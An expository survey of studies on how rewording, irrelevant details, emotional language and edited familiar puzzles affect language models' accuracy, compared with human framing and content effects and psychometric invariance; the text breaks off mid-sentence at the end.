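Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so the researchers who reran the test in March 2026 had to make their own version. They took 1,000 ordinary variants and had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant statement containing a number for each, guided by the three published examples. This gave 945 usable problems. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then separately labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 statements, or 12 percent, as truly irrelevant, even though the researchers had instructed Opus to avoid ambiguity.

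| Kept as truly irrelevant | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The shop gives 15 percent off purchases of 50 or more anchors (the order is smaller) | Reviewers later confirmed that 3 of Qasim's baskets were two-pointers, not three-pointers |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later total) | Last month the items were on sale for €12 each |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Last season the same bags held 8 kilograms each |

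On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed drops close to those in the original study. On the 117 retained problems, the drops were 0 to 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024, and its drop also disappeared once the doubtful statements were removed, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. Some of the removed statements would make the answer key wrong. For example, if three of Qasim's baskets were worth two points each, a model would be right to lower his total.

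The rerun has several weaknesses. Nobody outside Apple can check whether the original statements were as ambiguous as the new ones. The similar drops suggest that they were, but two different sets of problems can produce similar drops for different reasons. The two auditors also agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32. Some of GPT-5.5's decisions are hard to follow. For example, it kept Luis's absence in February but rejected last month's sale price, though both concern a period that the question isn't about.

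The retained set is also small, at 117 problems. With an accuracy of about 95 percent, the standard error is 2 points, so the test could easily miss a 4-point drop but not a 32-point one. Opus's more lenient audit kept 36 percent of the problems, or about 340, and the drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero.

A more serious problem is that both auditors were language models. Other models can probably ignore a statement easily if GPT-5.5 classifies it as obviously irrelevant, so the audit may have removed the statements most likely to mislead models along with the ambiguous ones. Human auditors could have distinguished misleading statements from ambiguous ones, but no people labelled the statements or tried to solve the problems.

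### Why a reader might use the extra fact

People usually mention a detail because it matters. If someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and adds that five were smaller than average, a listener may wonder whether the small ones count. School word problems also rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need, so a pupil with a number left over will often look for a mistake. Using the extra fact can therefore be a sensible guess about what the questioner meant, even though it gives the wrong answer.

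How sensible it is to use the added statement depends on the statement. The sale price leaves two possible prices for the same item. The kiwi problem is clearer because the question asks for the number of kiwis, and small ones still count. In the solution that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, o1-mini subtracts the smaller kiwis without giving a reason.

If a model uses the extra fact because it guesses that the questioner wants it used, then eight examples whose solutions ignore such facts should correct the guess. The examples didn't help Llama-3-8B or Phi-3, so this explanation is doubtful for those two small models. It is more plausible for GPT-4o and the two Claude models, whose errors disappeared when the ambiguous statements were removed. A prompt warning these models that some details might be irrelevant would test the explanation directly, because it leaves the statements themselves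 unchanged.

### A graduate economics exam

The rerun used grade-school arithmetic, which is easy for current models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without an economically irrelevant passage and with or without a request for a complete explanation. The median problem was 226 words long, and the median passage was 37. Each model answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

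To estimate the effect of the passage, Akimitsu fitted

*y* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*d* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*e* + *γ<sub>m</sub>* + *α<sub>q</sub>* + *ε*,

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *d* is 1 if the passage is present, and *e* is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The terms *γ<sub>m</sub>* and *α<sub>q</sub>* account for how good each model is and how hard each problem is, and *ε* is the error. The estimate of *β*<sub>1</sub> was −0.123, with a standard error of 0.027, so the passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27 points. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2.

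Models that reason at length by default lost nearly as many points as the others.

| Type of model | Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Drop | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points | 31% |

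Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because the differences between the three drops are small enough to be due to chance. That conclusion depends partly on how the drops are measured. As a share of the answers they would otherwise have got right, the models that reason by default lost about half as much as those with no reasoning mode. The 16 models in the middle row, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, ran with their reasoning switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with it on.

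The passage seems to have affected the models early in their solutions. When the prompt asked for an explanation, a judge model rated the written reasoning correct in 57.9 percent of responses without the passage and 45.9 percent with it. The final answer followed from that reasoning about as often with the passage (84.6 percent) as without it (85.9 percent). When the models answered incorrectly, they had usually reasoned coherently to that answer.

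It is hard to say what caused the drop. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data. The passages are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but the GSM-NoOp rerun shows how difficult it is to write a tempting statement that is also clearly irrelevant. In an economic model, an extra sentence about costs or preferences could easily look like another assumption. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether economists would misread the passages too. It also had no neutral passages of the same length, so some of the drop may come from the added length alone.

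### Emotional language

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) did control for length in *TEMPER*, a study of emotional language. They trained language models to rewrite problems in the voice of someone angry, disgusted, afraid, sad, joyful or surprised, while keeping every quantity. They rewrote 900 problems this way, 700 in arithmetic and 200 in school science, and tested 18 models.

In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, at 18 miles per hour throughout. He ends up 8 × 18 − 5 × 18 = 54 miles from his house. The small model Qwen-2.5-3B got this right. In the disgusted version, Elvis drives west for "a disgusting 5 hours", then has to "slobber his way back east" at "a measly 18mph". The model answered 234 for this version, the total distance driven (13 × 18).

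Accuracy usually fell by 2 to 10 points, and by less for the strongest models. Disgust lowered accuracy the most and joy the least. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K. Its last column is for versions in which a second rewrite had removed the emotion.

| Model | Original | Emotional | Emotion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.2% | 73.7% | 78.8% |
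| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |

As a control, Dokme and colleagues had a different model write neutral paraphrases as long as the emotional ones. In one, Elvis leaves his "comfortable" house and travels "steadily" west for "exactly" 5 hours. Accuracy changed by about 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. Archaic and bureaucratic versions caused no drop either, so extra length and an unusual style don't explain the losses from the emotional versions. A version with disgusting content but no emotional words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points.

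Misjudging what the user wanted could explain the errors on the kiwi problem, but it is a less plausible explanation here. Nobody would take "disgusting" as a hint to add two distances that should be subtracted. If the models had misjudged the user's intent, an instruction to ignore emotional language should have prevented the drop, but it helped only two of the eight models that received it and made the drop worse for five. Distraction is a better explanation, and it doesn't show that Qwen-2.5-3B lacks the method, since the model solved the same problem in plain language.

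For the strongest models, it isn't clear that emotion is the cause. Removing it recovered most of the points Llama-3.2-3B had lost, but almost none of GPT-4o's and none of GPT-5.4's. Whatever lowered the stronger models' scores must be present in the rewrites both with and without emotion, such as a slightly less precise statement of the problem. Dokme and colleagues found outright mathematical errors in only 0.12 percent of the rewrites, too few to explain the drop. On the science questions, emotional language lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.3 points.

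### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Answer-changing edits test for the opposite error, in which a model overlooks a change that matters and repeats the familiar solution.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 variants of them with different answers. The leading models solved nearly all of the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. Five smaller open models scored between 22 and 50 percent.

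In one of the original puzzles, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle, and each starts walking along the edge in a random direction. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They can't collide, so the answer is 0, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

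In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must have starved to death. The variant changes three years to three days. The same three companies' models still gave the original answer, with the false justification that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after three days without food. Lions can easily go that long without a meal.

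The official answer here is the room with the fires, apparently because the variant puts them in a fireplace. That answer is questionable, so a model's explanation is more revealing than its answer. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told their graders to reject any other explanation, even a plausible one. A few of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be reasonable.

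### Repeating the old answer as a sign of recitation

An edit that changes the answer has an advantage as a test of recitation (reproducing a remembered solution) because researchers know in advance which wrong answer recitation would produce. A model that miscounts the ants' possible directions could give many different fractions, but a model that recites will answer 3/4. If the edit adds irrelevant information instead, a model that works out the problem but misjudges what the questioner meant can give the same wrong answer as a model that matches patterns.

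| Explanation | Expected answer to the edited problem | Expected answer if the prompt guarantees that the text is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The familiar one | The familiar one |
| Careless mistake | Various wrong answers | Various wrong answers |
| The model suspects a typing error | The familiar one | The new one |

To use this advantage, researchers have to count how often a model gives the familiar answer, as well as how often it is wrong. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) did this in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* with 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit each problem in up to ten steps, replacing one important word at each step, for example "max" with "min". Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran these programs on the original problems' tests to count how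 many still solved the original problem.

Ismailov and Asanova count a program as adapting to the edit if it fails the old tests, and only 54 percent of the programs failed them. Even this figure may be too high, because broken programs also fail, and the models failed 8 to 15 percent of the unedited problems. It could also be too low if some edits did not change the results of the tests, since a correct new program would then pass them.

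The prompts also named the function to be written, which was a strong clue to the old problem. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the share of programs that failed the old tests rose to 66 percent. In a separate test, they kept the name but deleted most of the problem description. The models still passed the old tests about 85 percent of the time, evidently because they recognized the problem from very little text.

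*Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025) also used LeetCode and inferred memorization, but from the opposite error, failing a problem after a small change in wording. The study took 750 problems that GPT-4o had solved and replaced one keyword in each with a synonym, after which GPT-4o solved 93 percent. The failures are what one would expect if its memory depended on the exact wording, but the models in the other study recognized problems that had lost most of their words. GPT-4o might also have failed some of the remaining 7 percent on a second attempt at the original wording, since the set contained only problems it had solved once.

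### Edits that look like typing errors

If a function's name contains "max" but its description says "min", a sensible programmer might decide that the description is wrong. The phrase "randomly pick the clockwise direction" in the ant problem also looks like a mistake, because picking the only option isn't random. One model's output stated that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so the model had detected the edit and corrected it.

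Such a correction can be rational. The odds that an odd text is a slip, and not a deliberate edit, are

(people who meant the familiar problem / people who meant the edited one) × P(this slip).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people mean to send a model the familiar puzzle for each person who means to send this edited version. If one in 500 of those 1,000 makes the exact slip that produces the edited version, two people send it by mistake for each person who sends it on purpose, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the text contains a mistake. A guarantee that the text is correct should bring the probability of this slip close to zero, and the model should then solve the problem as written.

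Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 simple text problems in Chinese and changed a few words in each so that it needed a different solution. In one, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive away from each other instead of towards each other, so they never meet. Across 23 models, scores fell by an average of 52 points. The researchers then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be taken literally.

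| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

On average, the guarantee raised scores on the edited problems by 5 points, but they remained 47 points below scores on the originals. Suspected typing errors therefore explain some of the failures, but far from all. They explain more of the failures for o1 than for DeepSeek-R1.

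The remaining gap reflects more than recitation. The researchers chose originals that leading models could solve, so some drop is likely on any new problem. Also, 32 of the edited problems have no solution, and a model that has learned to give users an answer may be less likely to say so. The question about the cars is still how many hours they will take to meet, which implies that they will. But these objections apply to only part of the set, and a drop of 47 points on problems mostly at elementary-school level is very large.

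Some models also suspect a mistake in the prompt even when the prompt rules one out. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a model that was given a modified version of the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The prompt stated that this was *not* a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated that statement as a typo and solved the usual puzzle. It had read the edit, so it wasn't reciting blindly, but it gave so much weight to the familiar problem that almost nothing in the text could have changed its answer. A user would be no better off than with a model that had overlooked the edit.

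### Newer models

The most recent results come from riddles edited by Fascendini and colleagues. In one, the cowboy rides out on Monday.

| Model | Original riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the originals and the lowest of these four on the edited versions. Yet in the GSM-NoOp rerun it had almost no trouble ignoring clearly irrelevant statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 7 points, compared with 48 for its predecessor, so the failure isn't inherent to language models. The scores alone don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to read riddles more carefully or had edited riddles like these in its training data.

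Reasoning at length before answering doesn't guarantee success on these riddles. Both Gemini models do this by default, according to Akimitsu, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did hardly better on the edited versions than GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. Earlier results are mixed on how much such reasoning helps. On the puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved, but because they are different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Yan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ways, and on the edited problems it scored 25.1 percent with extended reasoning and 26.8 percent without.

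## Comparisons with people

A drop in a model's score after a prompt is reworded is evidence against reasoning only if reasoners don't show similar drops. People are the reasoners we know best, and psychologists have studied for decades how wording affects their answers. Some of the effects they found involve preferences, which have no correct answer, and others involve problems that people get right in one version and wrong in another.

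### Preferences and correct answers

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a risky one. One group saw the results described as lives saved, and another group saw them described as deaths.

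| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. The difference in their answers is a *framing effect*, a shift in choices or judgments between logically equivalent descriptions.

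Both programmes save 200 people on average (1/3 × 600 for the gamble), so a cautious person can reasonably prefer the certain one and a bolder person the gamble. Changing one's choice because the wording changed is harder to defend. Even so, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200.

For problems with a correct answer, the closer human parallel is a *content effect*, a shift in accuracy between problems of the same logical form but different subject matter. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a famous example, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are told the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They have to pick which cards to turn over to test the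 rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than a 3 would break the rule. Most people pick D, but far more pick 3 than 7. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved it less than half the time.

In another version of the task, cards showing beer, soda, 25 and 16 represent people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more participants correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

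Psychologists disagree about why people do better on the Wason selection task when the rule is about drinking beer than when the cards are abstract. People may have a general ability to look for counterexamples but fail to use it on the abstract version. Some psychologists think instead that people evolved a special ability to reason about social rules, in which case success on the beer version is weak evidence of general logical ability. The same question arises when a model solves one version of a problem and fails another.

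Some of the human examples involve puzzles and numbers rather than social rules. Studdiford and Lupyan cite a 1985 study by Kenneth Kotovsky and colleagues as evidence that people who can solve one puzzle may fail another with the same structure. They also cite Lupyan's finding that adults who can state the rule for telling odd from even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many of those who classify it correctly still consider it "less even" than 400.

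### Framing studies of models

Models show framing effects too. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, March 2026) reports one larger than the 50-point shift in the disease experiment. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models how they would vote if every living person had to choose between options A and B. One prompt states that anyone who picks A is guaranteed to survive and that those who pick B will die if B gets less than half of the votes. The other states that B voters will die if A gets a majority and that everyone will survive if B gets a majority.

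Each model answered each prompt 20 times in separate sessions. The models picked B in 4.3 percent of trials when the prompt guaranteed A's safety and in 68.8 percent when it mentioned everyone surviving, a shift of 64.5 percentage points. The shift varied greatly between developers. The three Mistral models went from never picking B to always picking it, while the three DeepSeek models only went from 25 to 35 percent.

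This vote has no correct answer either, since A protects the voter and B may protect others. The two prompts are also less equivalent than Wang and Zhang assume. The first guarantees A's safety but never states that B voters survive if B wins. The second never states that A voters survive if A wins. A reader can guess both, but only the second prompt spells out that a vote for B could help save everyone. Part of the shift may therefore be a sensible response to different information. Wang and Zhang tested no people, so it is unclear whether people would shift less.

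Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, report a similarly large swing in moral judgments. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether each model agreed that the people involved "should" take some action or, in another version, "should not" take it. They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By this measure, four small open models supported the action 24 percent of the time when the prompt contained "should" and 77 percent when it contained "should not".

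The models agreed with about a quarter of the proposals in both versions (24 and 23 percent), so that result needn't reflect a change of opinion. They would do the same if they ignored the word "not" or tended to disagree with any proposal. Elkins and Chun also had people classify a sample of the responses and found that their measure overstated genuine support by 38 percent. The commercial models were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially. Since adding "not" should reverse the answer, the small models' failure resembles the failures on edited riddles more than it resembles the human framing effect.

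Framing can also affect arithmetic. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems that compare two people's totals, such as how much money each spends. They asked six models whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came with 14 prompts. Some were neutral, some asked a leading question, such as whether Person A spent more, and some included a remark, for example that Person A often spends more.

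For each possible answer *y*, they calculated a directional error rate:

DirErr(*y*) = (problems on which the model wrongly answered *y*) / (problems for which *y* is wrong).

"More" is the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems. With one neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered "more" to about 56 of these (26 percent), while the small Qwen2.5-3B did so for 93 percent. The models rarely answered "equal" by mistake with neutral prompts, but when the prompt contained the word "equal", this error rate rose to as much as 94 percent in one case.

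Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models drift towards whichever comparison word the prompt contains, but their detailed results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 don't fit this very well. These are the model's rates of wrong "more" answers when the leading question or remark came at the end of the prompt.

| Prompt | Wrong "more" answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46% |
| Leading question with "more" | 20% |
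| Remark with "more" | 25% |
| Leading question with "less" | 31% |
| Remark with "less" | 58% |

The word "more" made this model less likely to answer "more" by mistake, possibly because the remarks describe the first person while the answer describes the second. If Person A often spends less, then "more" is a reasonable guess for Person B. The model may have been using the remark as a clue rather than repeating a word, though that is still an error when it could have done the sum.

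When the models wrote out their steps freely, most of the directional error rates fell below 30 percent. The rates fell less when the models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format, but in some of those errors only the final label was wrong. For example, a model would correctly work out that Person A spent less than Person B and then answer "less", although the question was about Person B.

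Naming a possible answer in the question has a similar effect. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to classify legal, medical and financial cases, such as a customer's plan to sue a national chain. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 55 to 62 percent with a neutral question and 70 to 90 percent when the question named the correct option. When it named a wrong option, seven of the nine scored lower than with the neutral question, and the other two scored a point or two higher.

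The yes-or-no version had more than 50 questions for each case, and no model answered all of them correctly for any case. But half of these questions contained a negative, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?" A "yes" to that can mean "yes, you're right" or "yes, it is", so people might also be confused. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Neither Shafiei and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues gave their questions to people, so their experiments can't show whether only models make these errors.

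### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues gave the same logic problems to 985 people and five language models. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2, all now several years old.

| Task | Example | Effect of content on people | Effect of content on models |
|---|---|---|---|
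| Simple inference | If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles? | Not significant | Not significant |
| Syllogisms | Does a conclusion follow from two statements? | More accurate when the logic agreed with their beliefs | The same for all five |
| Wason's cards | Which two cards test the rule? | More accurate with realistic rules | Significant for three, marginal for two |

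Suppose that all students read and that some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, and many people see this. But if we replace "are professors" with "write essays", people often accept the argument because its conclusion is true, even though the argument is still invalid. Both the people and the models in the experiment tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

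On the simple inferences and the syllogisms, the models tended to get the same individual problems wrong as people did. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer to answer.

On Wason's card puzzle, the models' errors differed somewhat from people's. People most often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3 in the original puzzle. The models did this less often and were more likely to include a card like F, which can't break the rule. The models also solved the puzzle more often than people did. But in some cases their errors looked more human when Lampinen and colleagues scored them with uncorrected probabilities. Most people did no better than chance. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules.

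Human scores also depend on the conditions of the test. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which people answered 90 percent of the reading questions correctly and models did worse. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses both of them. The question is whether anyone kissed Mary, and the expected answer is no.

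One hundred and twenty people answered the same questions as the models. Those who saw each text and its question together scored 85.2 percent, and those who could not look back at the text after seeing the question scored 73.0 percent. Falcon-180B-Chat (76 percent) and GPT-4 (81 percent) scored between the two groups, and OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly.

Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural, since people mainly reread when they haven't understood. But a Transformer can draw on every token of the text while it processes the question, so people who can reread are arguably a closer comparison. The study didn't vary the wording, so it doesn't measure people's sensitivity to it, but it does suggest that some apparent failures of comprehension are reasonable. Both people and several models did worse on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting,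 where one person's action usually implies the other's, so someone who thinks that Alice probably kissed Mary back has still understood the text.

The broadest comparison is Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday scenarios, which tested 142 people and 46 models. Each person completed 55 of 433 short scenarios by choosing between two endings. People chose correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They did worse than DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent) and GPT-5.2 (87 percent) but better than Gemma 4 12B (61 percent), the model whose answers most resembled theirs.

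| Relation | People's accuracy with distant things, such as cities | People's accuracy with nearby things, such as paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 64% | 58% |
| Directions relative to the person, such as "behind" | 75% | 67% |

The scenarios fell into 11 categories, each in two formats. Across these 22 groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma favoured the correct answer. The relationship was weaker for individual scenarios, but it held across the open models even after accounting for how common the word sequences were. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning for scenarios that people found harder.

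Changing a single noun could greatly change people's answers. In one scenario, there is coffee on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 percent of people correctly answered that it gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, less than 1 percent gave that answer. Gemma was even more sensitive than people to such changes. Across scenarios that differed only in a noun, its correlation with people was 0.40.

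By the standard of Jiang and colleagues, these people would not be genuine reasoners. Suppose that 100 people answered both questions, 78 solved only the coffee version, one solved both, and nobody solved only the stew version. Then *z* = −78/√78, or about −8.8. Errors this one-sided are extremely unlikely to be random slips.

People's errors may not be failures of reasoning either. People usually heat stew on a stove, so a reader told that Ali turns on the stove may assume Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their scenarios contain some ambiguity. The people who answered "warmer" may have made a sensible guess about an incomplete story, just as a model may guess that a questioner who mentions small kiwis wants them left out.

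To check that people weren't just careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another group and later repeated the questions its members had got wrong. People's accuracy in the two rounds correlated at 0.60. The researchers estimated that a wrong answer in the first round multiplied the odds of a wrong answer in the second by 3.84. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

These figures are somewhat unreliable, because the paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another, and doesn't explain how to estimate the effect of an earlier wrong answer if only the questions answered wrongly were asked again. The written justifications and the huge gap between coffee and stew are better evidence that the errors weren't careless.

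### Where people and models differ

Some similarities between people and models disappear when researchers edit the questions. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings, which led some researchers to suggest that models could replace the participants in some psychology experiments. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios, or in one case a single letter. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

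| Edit | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats becomes rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

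The models in this study were not sensitive enough. The edits changed what the person in the scenario had done, so the ratings should have changed. The models probably didn't mistake the edits for typing errors, because the instructions told both people and models that some words might seem strange but were not errors. None of the four models is recent, and a stronger one might notice the difference between "shaming" and "shaving". But the study shows that a close match on familiar questions can reveal little, since the models agreed with people almost perfectly until the questions differed from ones they may have seen in training.

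The opposite failure occurs with survey questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 series on 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew Research Center surveys. Some pairs differed in ways known to influence people. For example, people tend to agree with a statement when asked whether they agree, and to favour options near the top of a written list. Others differed only by typing errors or scrambled letters, which earlier research had found did not affect people's answers.

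No model reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and misspellings significantly shifted the answers of all nine models. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, increased this difference from people. Models with this training were generally less affected by the changes that influence people. Where misspellings significantly affected both a model with this training and its counterpart without it, the effect was on average 81 percent larger in the model with the training.

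Tjuatja and colleagues took their expectations about people from earlier research and did not give the misspelled surveys to people. The models they tested are old, but typing errors also lowered GPT-5's accuracy in Romanou and colleagues' tests, so the weakness is not limited to models from 2023. This sensitivity to typos may come from the tokenizer and have little to do with reasoning.

### The parity argument

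Studdiford and Lupyan object that if people still count as reasoners when irrelevant content changes their answers, the same sensitivity can't prove that a model doesn't reason. Their argument refutes the premise that wording doesn't affect reasoners, and it helps prevent anthropocentric bias.

A sceptic can reply that the people in these experiments weren't reasoning at the time. Someone who answers that the stew gets warmer may be reacting to a familiar association between stew and stoves, and would see the mistake after looking again. Studdiford and Lupyan largely agree. They believe both people and models answer such everyday questions by matching patterns, but that people can also reconsider their answers and recognize their errors.

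This reply supports a limited version of the inference from prompt sensitivity. If changing a noun changes an answer, that may well be a sign of pattern matching on that question, in a person or a model. But the sceptic has accepted that a system can match patterns on one occasion and reason on another. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that a model can't reason because it matched patterns on one question, since the same inference would give a false conclusion about people.

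The parity argument can't show that models reason, because people and models may give the same wrong answers for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired human-like content effects. Models may have copied the effects from text in which people make these mistakes. Or people and models may have independently learned the shortcut of favouring believable conclusions, which usually works because most of the statements that either encounters are believable.

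If the models copied people, their human-like errors show only that they imitate human text well, which is what their training rewards. If they learned the shortcut independently, the resemblance is more interesting, but it shows only that both use a shortcut, not that both can reason without it. Lampinen and colleagues propose testing the two explanations by changing a model's training data. For example, researchers could remove people's logical mistakes from the data and see whether the model still made them. Studdiford and Lupyan's interventions on attention heads give more direct evidence about causes, but only for the models.

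We credit people with reasoning because they construct proofs, explain their steps and correct their own mistakes, not because their answers stay the same when a question is reworded. The argument that people are sensitive to wording too therefore doesn't settle whether models reason, which has to be judged on similar evidence.

The argument is stronger when people make the same errors as the model. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used an invented probability of a drop for an error-prone reasoner, which could be replaced with an estimate from human results. If nearly everyone gets the stew question wrong, a model's failure on it is almost no evidence against reasoning. But if a change doesn't affect people's answers, as misspellings apparently don't in surveys, human error can't explain away a model's failure. The model might still be reasoning, because a machine that reasons can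 have weaknesses that people don't, such as those caused by its tokenizer.

The argument is also weaker when the problem is easy. Lampinen and colleagues found clear content effects in people on syllogisms and Wason's card task, but no significant effect on simple inferences. People's trouble with abstract versions of the card task is therefore a poor excuse for a model that fails an easy arithmetic problem when the names change. Mirzadeh and colleagues claim that new names would not confuse a grade-school student with real mathematical understanding. This could still be true, since the experiments described here mostly tested logic and everyday scenes.

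The fact that people also make mistakes matters less when judging the strongest models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. Studdiford and Lupyan caution that this doesn't prove these models use more abstract representations, since the models may instead have learned to adjust better to the task.

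## Psychometric tests of invariance

Comparing scores on two versions of a problem assumes that both versions test the same ability equally well. Examination boards face this issue whenever they print two forms of an exam or translate one. Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, offers several methods for checking the assumption. These methods require answers from many test takers (here, models).

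### Variance from models, questions and wordings

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, deals with scores that depend on the test conditions as well as the test taker. Researchers first decide which conditions they would accept as equally good, such as several wordings of the same instructions. They then estimate how well scores under some of these conditions predict scores under the others.

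Suppose that every model answers every question in every wording, and that each wording is a template that fits all the questions. The score of model *m* on question *i* in wording *w* is then

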